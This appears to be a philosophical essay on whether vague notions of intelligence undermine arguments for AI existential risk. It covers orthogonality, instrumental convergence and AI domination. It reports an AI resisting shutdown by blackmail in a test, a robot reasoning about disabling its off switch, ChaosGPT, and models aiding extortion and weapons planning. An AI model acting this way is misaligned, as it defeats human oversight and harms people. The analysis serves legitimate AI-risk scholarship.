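In *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* (artificial general intelligence), Bruiger (2021) objects that people use "intelligence" both for what a system does and for an inner capacity that is supposed to explain it. In a play by Molière, a character says that a sleeping potion works because it contains a "dormitive principle", which just means that it makes people sleep. Bruiger thinks that intelligence is often an explanation of this kind, as if clever systems contained a special substance,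 which he calls "smartonium", a term borrowed from another philosopher.

His complaint is fair when someone infers a machine's intelligence from a successful break-in and then uses that intelligence to explain the break-in. It is weaker when the evidence of intelligence is independent of the break-in. "Sugar dissolves because it is soluble" poorly explains what happened in one cup of tea, but someone who knows that sugar is soluble can predict that it will dissolve in the next cup. Similarly, a machine's results on a range of old problems may predict how it will do on a new one.

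People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Bruiger reports the criticism that *g* is only a name for these correlations, but he also quotes evidence that it predicts school results and job performance. The correlations need not hold among machines. Legg and Hutter note that a program written for standard test questions might get a respectable IQ score and be almost useless at anything else.

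An argument about danger doesn't require intelligence to be something inside a system beyond its performance. Legg and Hutter imagine a machine that performs superbly by looking up every answer in an impossibly large table. They don't care whether it "really" thinks, and the answer wouldn't change the harm it could do.

Bruiger's earlier paper, *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?* (2018), called "superintelligence" an abstraction without coherent meaning, because it extends a narrow human idea of problem-solving far beyond humans. Bruiger prefers a biological definition, in which intelligence is ultimately the capacity to survive. But by that definition every living species is intelligent enough for its own surroundings, and Legg and Hutter remark that bacteria might rank as the most intelligent. Drug-resistant bacteria are dangerous, but most people who ask whether a machine is more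 intelligent than a human are not asking which is better at surviving.

### No single scale

Even if we can measure each ability, there may be no correct way to add them up. Suppose three systems have these scores out of 100.

| System | Programming | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 70 |
| C | 95 | 80 |

With equal weights, A and B both average 65. If programming counts double, A leads by about 73 to 63, and if negotiation counts double, B leads by about 67 to 57. Which of them is more intelligent therefore depends on the weights someone chooses. But C beats both whatever the weights are, because it is better at everything.

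Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires superiority to humans in virtually all domains of interest. A machine that was better than humans in every domain would outrank them on any reasonable scale of intelligence. "Virtually all" leaves room for dispute, since the exceptions could include an ability that a harmful plan requires, such as winning people's trust.

Bruiger adds that no fixed test of general intelligence is possible, because someone could always design a test that a given agent would fail. Leike and Hutter prove an exact version of this. For an agent that is optimal on one reference machine, they construct another reference machine on which it scores close to zero while other agents score close to 1. Even so, some tests are more relevant than others. The head of a bank's security team, for example, has no reason to care whether an AI agent would fail a test designed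 specifically to defeat it.

### Arguing with a vague word

Many sound arguments contain vague words. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose before he is bald, but a man with no hair is bald wherever we draw the line. Philosophers call each way of making a vague word exact a sharpening. An argument can rely on a vague word if it holds under every reasonable sharpening, provided it uses the same one throughout.

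One modest claim in the argument for AI risk is that, of two systems with the same goal and the same access to the world, the more intelligent one will get closer to the goal. This is true of most tasks if intelligence is meant in the working sense, and nearly true by definition if it means optimisation power. It can fail if intelligence is measured by Υ, because the crude learner scores higher than Deep Blue but would lose to it at chess. It can also fail on Chollet's measure, because a quick learner who has never practised will lose to a slow one who has practised for years.

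A defender could reply that the last two measures are poor readings of "intelligent" here, because their inventors wanted to capture breadth or learning, while the claim is about performance on a particular task. That seems reasonable to me, but it is simpler to name the capability. Lawmakers can limit the alcohol in a driver's blood without defining drunkenness, and the limit is useful because blood alcohol predicts accidents. AISI's 32 steps work in a similar way, since a model that can take over a protected network is a reason for concern whether or not anyone calls it intelligent.

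This answers much of Adams's complaint, but evidence about one capability then supports conclusions only about the dangers that depend on that capability. For example, a good result in computer security is weak evidence that a model could win an election.

### Levels far above human

The reply is much weaker when the argument depends on how far a system surpasses humans. "A thousand times more intelligent than a human" could mean a thousand times as fast, a thousand copies working together, or something else, and the first two may have very different consequences.

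IQ scores don't help define intelligence for this argument, because they compare people with other people. The average score is 100, and the standard deviation in the United States is usually 15. On the normal curve used for the scores, about one person in a billion would have an IQ of 190 or more. An IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above average, and no population is large enough to give that number a meaning.

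The formal measures differ on whether such a level could exist. In Leike and Hutter's version of Υ, every score lies between 0 and 1, so if a human scored 0.01, no machine could be more than a hundred times as intelligent. If intelligence is measured as optimisation power, an increase from 10 bits to 20 could count as doubling the score or as hitting a target 1,024 times smaller. Chollet holds that a fair comparison needs tasks both systems can learn and a level of skill both can reach. His scale can therefore show that a machine reaches human expertise faster than people do, but not how far above them it is once it passes the highest level they could reach.

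Bostrom's definition avoids some of these problems, but it only ranks the machine above humans at everything. The argument also depends on how large the machine's advantage is, because that advantage has to outweigh the handicaps that Grace describes. Chess ratings measure the gap between players using the results of their games against one another. No machine has played a comparable series of matches against a society, so nobody can convert "far above human" into a probability of winning. A defender of the argument does better to list what a takeover would require, such as the machine copying itself to other computers without being noticed, and to ask for evidence on each item.

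### Runaway growth

The same difficulty affects the idea of an "intelligence explosion", which goes back to Good. A machine that is better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, which could design another, and so on. Suppose that the intelligence scores of successive generations are

1, 2, 4, 8, 16

This looks like an explosion. Now replace each score with its logarithm to base 2:

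0, 1, 2, 3, 4

The machines and their order are the same, but the growth is now steady. If a score only ranks systems, no series is more correct than another, so the word "explosion" describes the choice of scale as much as it describes the machines.

The claim that each generation of machines arrives faster than the last is about time, which has a unit, so it doesn't depend on how anyone measures intelligence. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, there is no limit to the number of redesigns within two years. This is only arithmetic, since real machines need chips and electricity. Even without those constraints, the machines may not improve much. If the first redesign saves eight hours on some task, the second four, the third two and so on, the total saving never reaches sixteen hours, however many redesigns there are.

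Anyone making a claim about runaway growth therefore has to say what is growing and measure it in units that matter for the danger, such as hours of work or the cost of an attack. On AISI's harder network, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra. Two models are too few to show whether the improvement is speeding up. A longer series would still be evidence only about break-ins and would not show that other abilities were growing too.

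## Do the premises of the argument use the same notion of intelligence?

A vague word does no harm in an argument if it keeps one meaning throughout. But someone might argue that heavy drinkers risk liver disease, that a man who weighs 130 kilos and drinks only tea is a heavy drinker, and that he therefore risks liver disease. Each premise is true in some sense of "heavy drinker", but no single sense makes both true, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Philosophers call this mistake equivocation. Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the standard argument for AI risk equivocates on "intelligence".

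They reconstruct the argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They call the first premise the "singularity claim", and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think each premise is true if one reads it charitably, and they do not object that nobody has defined intelligence.

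### Two senses of the word

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as having the same abilities as humans, but to a greater degree, which is why people might be unable to control it. Müller and Cannon call this *general intelligence*, by which they mean the full range of human cognitive abilities, including the ability to reflect on one's goals.

The orthogonality thesis, however, is about intelligence in Bostrom's narrower sense of means-ends reasoning. This *instrumental intelligence* is skill at reaching whatever goal is given, and it doesn't imply an ability to question that goal. Legg and Hutter's formula measures intelligence in this sense, because the rewards are set from outside the agent.

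| Sense of "intelligence" | Out of human control? | Compatible with any goal? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General in both premises | Yes | No, because the system could reconsider its goals | Second premise false |
| Instrumental in both premises | No, because the system is too narrow | Yes | First premise false |
| General in the first, instrumental in the second | Yes | Yes | Conclusion doesn't follow |

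Someone might reply that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so whatever is true of instrumental intelligence must be true of general intelligence. Müller and Cannon answer that the orthogonality thesis would then cover only one part of general intelligence. A system's skill at finding means does not limit its goals, but its other abilities still might.

They think so because people reflect on their goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could one day wonder whether it was worth doing, and stop. A defender of orthogonality could claim that intelligent agents cannot reflect in this way, would not do so, would never revise a goal afterwards, or would revise it but not act on the new one. Müller and Cannon reply that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones.

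That is true, but it doesn't refute the thesis, which is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Many people give up chess, but that doesn't show that nobody could play it for life. A critic needs the much stronger claim that all or nearly all agents above some level of intelligence would drop a harmful goal. Human history offers little support for that claim, since some very able people have thought at length about terrible goals and kept them.

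### Why a superhuman Go program threatens nobody

Suppose, then, that both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon point out that AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero already have this kind of intelligence at a superhuman level, and ask why they pose no existential risk. Connecting AlphaGo to the internet wouldn't make it dangerous. It would go on choosing moves, because it contains no information about anything except the game. So the programs' inability to affect anything beyond the board doesn't explain why they pose no existential risk.

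Müller and Cannon describe this limit as a "frame", the set of things that count as relevant to a problem. An adult playing chess with a small child can step outside the frame and let the child win so that both enjoy the game. A chess program can't do this. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro imagined a chess computer that does leave the frame. It works out that it would play better with more computing power and a secure electricity supply, and that it can't win if somebody switches it off. This computer could endanger people, but according to Müller and Cannon its intelligence is no longer merely instrumental, because moving between frames is a mark of general intelligence.

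Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with "AlphaGo+++", an imaginary, massively improved Go program. On the standard argument, AlphaGo+++ could work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it should rob a bank and bribe its opponent, but it could never think that "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary. They ask why a machine that can realise that the power supply is relevant should stop before it realises that its goal may not be worth pursuing.

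But one can draw a principled line between questions about means and questions about ends. The power supply and the bribe are means of winning, and finding them takes a wide knowledge of the world. Whether winning is worthwhile is a question about the end, and a system could know a great deal about means without ever having cause to raise it. Another of Müller and Cannon's examples compares a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle in order to win the war. The general considers far more than the soldier does, but her end is still to win the war, and she can pursue it without asking whether the war should be fought at all.

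The adult at the chessboard is a similar case, since winning was never his reason for playing. So the examples show that a dangerous system would need a much wider frame than AlphaGo has, but not that a system with a wide frame would judge its own final goal.

### The present goal judges the revision

Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He reasons that a superintelligence must be able to reflect on its goals, because humans can and it surpasses them in virtually everything. It would also act on any goal it had revised, because in AI research a system's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He considers it an open question how often it would reflect on its final goals, and the answer may depend on its design.

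That leaves the possibility that it would reflect but not revise, which carries most of his case. Suppose that a paperclip maximiser considers whether to take up the preservation of ecosystems instead. It needs some standard for comparing the two goals, and until it has changed its goal, the only standard it has is the number of paperclips. Write *U* for that number and *V* for the proposed new goal. The machine switches only if

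E[*U* | adopt *V*] > E[*U* | keep *U*]

where E stands for the expected value. Both sides of the inequality count paperclips. The merits of *V* appear nowhere in it, so thinking harder about ecosystems changes nothing. If the machine expects to make a billion paperclips by keeping its goal and a thousand by switching, it keeps its goal.

But a machine can sometimes have a purely instrumental reason to change its final goal. Häggström imagines a still more powerful AI that captures the paperclip maximiser and tells it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its final goal. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor comes across. If it agrees, the captor will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips. Agreeing would lead to at least 10^17 paperclips and refusing to almost none, so the maximiser rewrites its goal. Häggström expects such changes to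 be rare outside bargains and threats.

He applies the same idea to the Go program. Calling a thought "accessible" to a machine could mean that the machine can consider whether the thought is true, or that the machine can come to accept it. A superintelligence could consider any thought that a human can. But greater intelligence makes some thoughts *harder* to accept because they are false, such as the thought that the moon is made of green cheese. One thought on Müller and Cannon's forbidden list is that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. For a machine whose only goal is to win at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If the number of wins stays the same, the killing has zero utility, and the machine rejects the thought because it is intelligent enough to see that the thought is false.

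This answer depends on defining moral words by the machine's goal, but someone who says that keeping a promise is better than breaking it doesn't mean that keeping it wins more games. Häggström anticipates this objection and supplies definitions that don't mention Go. The machine could accept that "killing all humans breaks the Ten Commandments" or that "killing all humans reduces the balance of pleasure over suffering" and then ignore it, because neither claim bears on winning games. This second answer is better because it works whatever the moral words mean.

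Häggström is less convincing in his reply to the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who asked why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view of what is valuable. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal had never been to maximise paperclips, but something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". No behaviour could then count against him, because he can redescribe any change of goal as part of the original goal. He later admits that the reply is somewhat circular. It assumes that a final goal can be stable, which is part of what he set out to defend.

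### If there are moral truths

Häggström concedes that his reasoning could fail if three disputed philosophical claims are all true. The first, *moral realism*, is that some moral truths are objective. The second, which he calls *moral cognitivism*, is that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them. The third, his version of *moral internalism*, is that any sufficiently intelligent agent who knows them must act on them. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it is true, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would discover that its goal was wrong and abandon it.

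He doubts the Tall Order but gives it some probability, so he thinks it reduces the risk without removing it. Suppose the risk of an existential catastrophe is 10% if the Tall Order is false and zero if it is true. Someone who gives the Tall Order a probability of 0.2 should then put the risk at 0.8 × 10%, or 8%. This defends the very modest conclusion that there is some risk. The size of the risk depends on the 10%, and the dispute about the meaning of "intelligence" gives no basis for that number.

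Even a perfectly moral machine might be bad for people. Häggström recalls a passage in which Bostrom supposes that only pleasure has value. A moral superintelligence would then have reason to convert all matter, including human bodies, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which humanity keeps the Milky Way and the machine converts the rest.

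Müller and Cannon consider another way to defend the orthogonality thesis, which is to say that no goal is better than any other, so reflection has nothing to discover. They argue that "existential risk" would then mean only a risk according to the speaker's own ethics, and that those who warn of it should admit this. Häggström calls this a straw man. He doubts that moral truths are objective, yet he argues about ethics almost every day. He also doesn't need this defence, because even if preserving ecosystems were objectively the better goal, a machine that compares goals by counting paperclips would not adopt it for that reason unless the Tall Order held.

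Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with an intermediate position. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system that reflects on its goal could settle on almost any goal, and according to the Tall Order it could settle on only one. On the intermediate position there may be a few dozen such goals, some good for people and some fatal, and developers would have to start the system near a good one. The forum essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* also accepts that strange minds are possible, but it denies that a stupid goal would survive open-ended reflection. That may be right, but it would help people only if the reflection came before the harm.

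### Understanding morality and caring about it

The most careful defence of orthogonality among the later replies is Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024). He agrees that a superintelligence would probably be excellent at moral reasoning, but this is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence from final goals. A machine could write the best papers in moral philosophy without having any goal that those papers would help it achieve.

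Dung also thinks that the internalist part of the Tall Order is less help than it seems. Strong internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is motivated to do it. They don't usually deny that there could be a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice and feels no inclination to follow it, but they say that his moral judgements are not genuine. They will say the same about a machine that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, so their view does not rule out such a machine.

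The Tall Order is also a minority view. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower.

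Critics have one argument that doesn't assume that recognizing a moral truth is enough to motivate anyone. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suggests that sensitivity to moral considerations and sensitivity to ordinary evidence may develop together, so that a machine couldn't easily acquire one without the other. In support, he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. In a later summary of his own paper, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's similar observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. The pattern is encouraging, though two Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were enthusiastic Nazis. Scientists also grow up among other people, with human needs and emotions, so a link between their intelligence and their morals may not extend to machines.

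Railton's suggestion is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because it concerns what usually happens, not what is possible. But if it were true of machines, it would still undermine the argument for AI risk. That makes it a more serious threat to the argument than any proof that a paperclip maximiser is a contradiction, such as the one *Intelligence Entails Ethics* (Morari 2026) claims to offer.

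Dung accepts that humans seem to change their final goals quite often. He suggests that our truly final goals might be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. Hunger strikers are an awkward case for him, though they presumably stay hungry. His other answer is that machines may simply differ from us. In reinforcement learning, the training method behind many AI systems, developers choose a reward and the system gets better at obtaining it, whatever the reward is. Some video-game programs have learned to go round in circles collecting points without ever playing the game properly. Dung leaves open whether developers could train much broader abilities with just any reward. (How actual models behave is a separate body of evidence, and it bears on whether unfriendliness is the better ground for the argument.)

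A machine that needs people's cooperation has an instrumental reason to treat them well, but only while it needs them. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) considered this as one of three routes from intelligence to benevolence, along with lasting benevolent dispositions and valuing human welfare for its own sake. They judged all three insufficient or unlikely unless developers deliberately designed for them.

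### Can a machine that misreads an instruction be intelligent?

Melanie Mitchell objects to an earlier step in the argument. Russell had imagined a superintelligent climate control system that is told to restore carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level and decides to do so by reducing the human population to zero. In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, Mitchell (2019) replies that such a machine would lack common sense, and that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense, values and social judgement. In her view, a generally intelligent machine would develop its goals along with its other abilities by living in human society, and nobody could simply insert them. She acknowledges that she can't prove this view of general intelligence.

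Russell and Mitchell debated whether "the quest for true AI" is a great existential risk in a February 2021 podcast, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021). People sometimes confuse this with the public Munk Debate held in Toronto in June 2023, in which Russell did not take part. In that debate, Mitchell and Yann LeCun opposed Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*.

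In the podcast, Russell compared AI systems with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and so lost his food and family. The Computing Community Consortium, an American computing research body, summarises his case as a warning against fixed objectives, such as maximising clicks on a webpage. Mitchell answered that researchers are far from superintelligence and don't yet understand what intelligence is. She was more worried about surveillance, bias and untrustworthy systems already in use.

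Russell and Mitchell disagree partly about what "intelligent" means. In Russell's sense, a system is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives, so the climate machine qualifies if it gets the carbon dioxide down. It doesn't qualify in Mitchell's sense. The danger to people is the same whichever definition is correct. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* adds that an AI system may have outstanding general intelligence and still fail at some task that looks obvious to us, so one absurd error wouldn't settle whether the machine is intelligent.

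The climate machine need not misread anything, either. A clever tax adviser may know exactly what parliament intended and use the loophole anyway, because her client pays her to lower his tax bill. A machine could correctly predict that its engineers would be horrified, and carry on, if its goal is to reach a certain carbon dioxide level rather than to win their approval. Common sense protects people only if the machine's goal is to do what they meant. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) found that language models mostly agree with humans about dilemmas from science fiction, and infers that broadly capable systems are unlikely to make paperclip-style mistakes. Its results are good evidence that the models understand what people want, but they don't establish that a system with that understanding would have the goal of doing it.

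Mitchell also makes a factual claim that doesn't depend on her choice of word. She thinks nobody could build a system that had wide abilities but lacked humanlike values, because in humans intelligence is bound up with emotions, social life and the body. Her *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) cites research on embodied cognition, the theory that thinking depends on having a body, and concludes that it is "not at all clear" whether these attributes can be separated. This caution is appropriate, since all the evidence comes from humans. The AI models that broke into AISI's hardened network had no bodies, so some dangerous skills evidently don't require one. It is harder to say whether a system could run a whole takeover without absorbing human values. According to Towards Data Science's *Existential risk from AI*, Mitchell sees a serious risk in systems that reach their goals by "dangerously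 creative" means, which is quite close to what worries Russell.

### The argument with one sense throughout

Müller and Cannon are right that an argument which switches between general and instrumental intelligence is invalid. Their further claim, that no single sense will do for both premises, is much less secure. A defender can restate the argument with the working sense of intelligence throughout:

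1. Developers may build a system that is so good at finding means, across so many situations, that people could not control it.
2. Such a system could keep a final goal whose pursuit would destroy humanity.
3. Therefore such a system could destroy humanity.

The working definition of intelligence requires success in varied situations, so it excludes AlphaGo but includes Omohundro's chess computer. A system can meet the definition whether or not it questions its final goal. Müller and Cannon's version of the argument says that the system "would" be out of control, while the restated version says that it "could" be. When readers raised this difference, Müller and Cannon confirmed that they had meant "would", but accepted that the argument might not need the stronger word.

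With this repair, both premises and the conclusion are only about what is possible. To conclude that the danger is *likely*, one must still add that developers would probably end up with a harmful goal, that the goal would last long enough to matter, and that the system's advantage would outweigh the handicaps that Grace describes. Häggström's inequality helps to show that the goal would last, but only for a system with a definite final goal by which it judges everything else. Many real systems may not be built that way.

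Critics of the argument must show that whatever process gives a system broad enough abilities to defeat human control also tends to give it goals that are safe for people, or a readiness to change unsafe goals in the right direction. Showing that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals is not enough, since Häggström and Dung agree that it could. Railton and Mitchell use human psychology to argue for a link between broad abilities and safe goals, but neither has shown that it holds for machines.

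### Back to the mine

Müller and Cannon criticize the argument for existential risk, but they end by warning that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage, perhaps a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly. On their account, such a machine is like a land mine in that neither evaluates whether the harm it does is worthwhile. Unlike a mine, however, instrumental AI can look for another route to its goal when someone blocks the first.

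Skill at finding means tends to make a system with a bad goal more dangerous. The ability to reconsider a goal could make it safer, just as a sentry who sees a child on the path can decide not to fire. The mine has neither ability, and the Go program has the first only within its game. Whether a system's intelligence makes it dangerous or safe therefore depends on which of these abilities it has and, if it can reconsider its goals, on what would lead it to change them.

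## Is unfriendliness the property that makes an AI system dangerous?

If skill at finding means does harm only when it serves a bad goal, perhaps people should worry about the goal, not intelligence. On this proposal, an AI system is dangerous because it is unfriendly, in the older sense that achieving its goals would harm people. The proposal explains why the Go program is harmless, since nobody is hurt when it wins. It also suits critics like Pinker, who think people who fear AI confuse being smart with wanting power.

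A system can be dangerous without being unfriendly. A landmine has no goals, friendly or unfriendly, but it can still blow off the foot of anyone who steps on it.

Unfriendliness isn't sufficient to make an AI system dangerous either. In April 2023 an anonymous programmer set up ChaosGPT, an agent built on OpenAI's language models, and told it to destroy humanity. It searched the web for the most powerful nuclear weapons and posted some threats on Twitter, but it got no further because it had no means of achieving its goal.

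Write *a* for the chance that a system tries to do some harmful thing, and *s* for the chance that it succeeds if it tries. The chance that it does the harm deliberately is

*P* = *a* × *s*

For ChaosGPT, *a* was close to 1 and *s* was close to 0. For a brilliant system that never tries, *a* is close to 0 and *s* is close to 1. Asking whether the goal or the skill makes a system dangerous is a bit like asking whether length or width makes a field large. Unfriendliness raises *a* and intelligence raises *s*, so both contribute to danger, and each matters more when the other is high. The formula leaves out accidents, so it does not cover the mine.

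### A definition that is not empty

Defining "unfriendly" as "would harm us" would make every unfriendly system dangerous by definition, but the word would then also apply to a dangerous flight of stairs. The only way to find out whether a system was unfriendly would be to wait for the harm, and calling it unfriendly afterwards would not explain why the harm happened. Yudkowsky's early definition has nearly the same problem, because it describes Friendly AI by the benefit and harm that its actions produce.

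A better definition has two parts. A system is unfriendly if

1. it has a goal, and
2. an agent with that goal, and enough power to use any means it liked, would seriously harm people in pursuing it.

A system has a goal, in this sense, to the extent that it adapts its behaviour to reach the same result when circumstances change. Researchers can test for this in a sealed setting, where nobody gets hurt, by blocking the usual route and watching whether the system finds another. The mine fails the first part of the definition. The paperclip maximiser meets both parts, although it bears no ill will towards anyone.

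The second part describes what would happen if the agent had enough power, and leaves open whether it does. ChaosGPT was therefore both unfriendly and harmless, so the claim that a system is dangerous because it is unfriendly is no longer true by definition.

If instrumental convergence is as strong as its defenders believe, however, a sufficiently powerful agent would harm people in pursuit of almost any simple goal, even winning at chess. Nearly every system with such a goal would then count as unfriendly under this definition, so the word would hardly help anyone tell which ones are dangerous.

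### The drive to dominate

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that intelligence helps achieve goals but never supplies them. They think humans associate intelligence with dominance because our ancestors were often violent primates who used their wits to rise in the group. Machines did not go through natural selection, so they have no survival instinct and no reason to want to rule anybody.

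Zador and LeCun argue that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. The females are presumably no less intelligent than the males. Among humans, too, the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

This is a good argument against the idea that intelligence brings a drive to dominate. But instrumental convergence doesn't require one. In an online debate with LeCun and Zador in 2019, Russell pointed out that a robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even if fetching coffee is its only goal. LeCun replied that anyone building a powerful machine would put safeguards into its objective. That may be so, but it shifts the dispute from what intelligence implies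 to how well engineers can write objectives.

The appeal to evolution has another weakness. Language models did not evolve, but developers trained them on text written by humans, who did, and the models could pick up human habits of self-preservation from it. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who have analysed how humanity might survive AI, cite a test reported by Anthropic in which its Claude model tried to blackmail its supervisor to avoid being shut down. The test was built to provoke such behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use, but it does show that a system can act to preserve itself without an evolutionary history of its own.

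### How strong is the instrumental reason?

A reason to resist being switched off can be real and still too weak to matter. Suppose that the coffee robot faces a probability *p* that somebody will switch it off on the way. It could disable its switch first, but there is a 5% chance that its owner would notice and stop it for good. It then delivers the coffee with probability

1 − *p* if it leaves the switch alone

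0.95 if it disables the switch

Disabling the switch benefits the robot only if *p* is greater than 5%. An owner who seldom uses the switch but often inspects it gives the robot a good reason to leave it alone. A more intelligent robot might reduce the risk of discovery to 1%, and would then disable the switch at a much lower *p*.

Cappelen and colleagues discuss this issue in a reply to Rory Svarc, a critic who defends the prospects of aligning AI with human values. Svarc argues that conflicting goals need not lead to destruction. States have conflicting goals and seek power, yet most do not try to wipe each other out, partly because they care at least a little about people elsewhere.

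Cappelen and colleagues accept the general point but see two differences. First, peace between states depends on deterrence, and humanity might be unable to do enough damage to deter a vastly more powerful AI. Second, they are considering a period of thousands of years, over which states might well cause a catastrophe of that size too. The first difference, which is about power, seems to me more important. An AI with the same goals but roughly human power would have to bargain with people as states do with one another.

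They also acknowledge that the strength of the argument from instrumental convergence is unsettled. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has shown that some versions of it fail in standard decision theory if one knows nothing about the AI's goals. One way to strengthen the argument is to assume more about the AI's circumstances. If people constantly delete AI systems, replace them with newer ones and take the proceeds of their work, the systems have more to gain from resisting, which means a higher *p* in the coffee example.

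The estimate then multiplies three probabilities: that an AI seeks power and self-preservation, that people treat it very badly, and that catastrophe follows if both happen. Cappelen and colleagues give no figures, but invented values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 would give 4%. That would be enough for their argument, because they use instrumental convergence as one consideration among several and need it to lower the probability that alignment succeeds by only a few percentage points. The claim that almost any goal would probably lead to catastrophe would require a much higher figure.

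A powerful AI with harmful goals might face other AIs that people had managed to align. Cappelen and colleagues describe a simple model in which the aligned and misaligned systems bargain instead of fighting, and each group gets resources in proportion to its numbers. If half of the systems were aligned, humanity would end up with about half of the resources. Cappelen and colleagues note that this could fail if the systems fought after all, if the misaligned ones could easily destroy humanity anyway, or if alignment made the aligned ones less capable than their rivals. The harm that an unfriendly system does therefore depends partly on whether others can stop it.

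### Obedient systems and harmful users

A system can also be dangerous when the harmful goal is someone else's. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes several cases Anthropic disclosed in August 2025. One criminal used Claude Code, a version of Anthropic's Claude model that can run commands on a computer, to steal data and extort money. The model chose which data to take and how much ransom to demand. Another criminal with little technical skill used Claude to build ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, and sold it to others.

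The same article reports that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. In simulated misuse, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 complied with little resistance when asked to help plan terrorist attacks and design biological weapons. Both companies cautioned that these artificial tests might not reflect how the models behave in real use. Zador and LeCun do not dispute this kind of danger. They expect people to turn AI into weapons, and think that the robots will stay under human command even in the worst case.

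A model can obey an extortionist without being unfriendly itself. An hour later the same model may be helping a baker with her accounts, and nothing inside it has changed. Someone might say that the model takes on the extortionist's goal and is unfriendly for as long as it works for him, but if the word applies only while a criminal is using the model, it describes the criminal.

Making a system more obedient also does nothing to prevent this kind of harm. Obedience protects people from the system's own goals, but an obedient system will help users who have harmful goals. Suppose a model has ten million users, and one in 100,000 of them wants to hurt somebody. A perfectly obedient model will help a hundred people do harm. To prevent this, developers have to build a model that sometimes refuses, or restrict who can use it. A model that refuses has to judge which requests are harmful, and a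 model that acts on its own judgement could also resist its developers' attempts to correct it.

### The pets of a kind owner

In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that computers might take control and, if we were lucky, keep us as pets. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would be a disaster even if our owners were kind and nobody involved had a harmful goal.

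He relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, which holds that being free takes more than the familiar condition that nobody stops you from doing what you want. A slave whose master happens to leave him alone all day does what he wants, but only because the master allows it. Pettit says that one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices that the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful party to consider the interests of those affected. A superintelligence that could overrule people whenever it liked would therefore dominate them, even if it never did overrule them.

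Sparrow argues that even if a friendly AI interfered only in people's interests, its power would still be arbitrary, like a benevolent dictator's. A democratic government also has great power, but citizens can contest its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. People could do neither with a superintelligence if those who warn about it are right that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power.

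A second reply is that engineers might build an AI that was guaranteed never to *want* to harm people. Sparrow thinks this still falls short, because the machine could harm them if it wanted to. He thinks freedom requires a machine that could not act against human interests, presumably because its design made the desire impossible. He doubts that people could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Fixing its motives permanently would also be risky, since any mistake in its idea of human interests would become permanent too.

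Sparrow expects domination by an AI to change how people live even if it never harms them. They would have a reason to flatter it, as dogs try to please whoever feeds them, and they would find it hard to make plans without wondering how it might react. He concludes that worrying about making AI friendly is a distraction, and that if superintelligence is a real prospect, people should reconsider whether to do research that could lead to it.

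Sparrow's standard may be too strict. A country's army could usually overthrow its elected government, and any ten of your neighbours could probably overpower you. Most people still count themselves free, because laws, habits and the likely resistance of others make both improbable. If a low enough probability is enough for freedom in these cases, a very reliable guarantee about an AI's motives might be enough too. Sparrow could answer that the army depends on other citizens for its pay and recruits, while a superintelligence might depend on nobody.

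The harm he describes also differs from the one in the standard argument for AI risk, because nobody has to die for it to happen. But anyone who counts a permanent loss of freedom as a serious harm has to accept that a system with no harmful goals could cause it.

### Narrow training, broad harm

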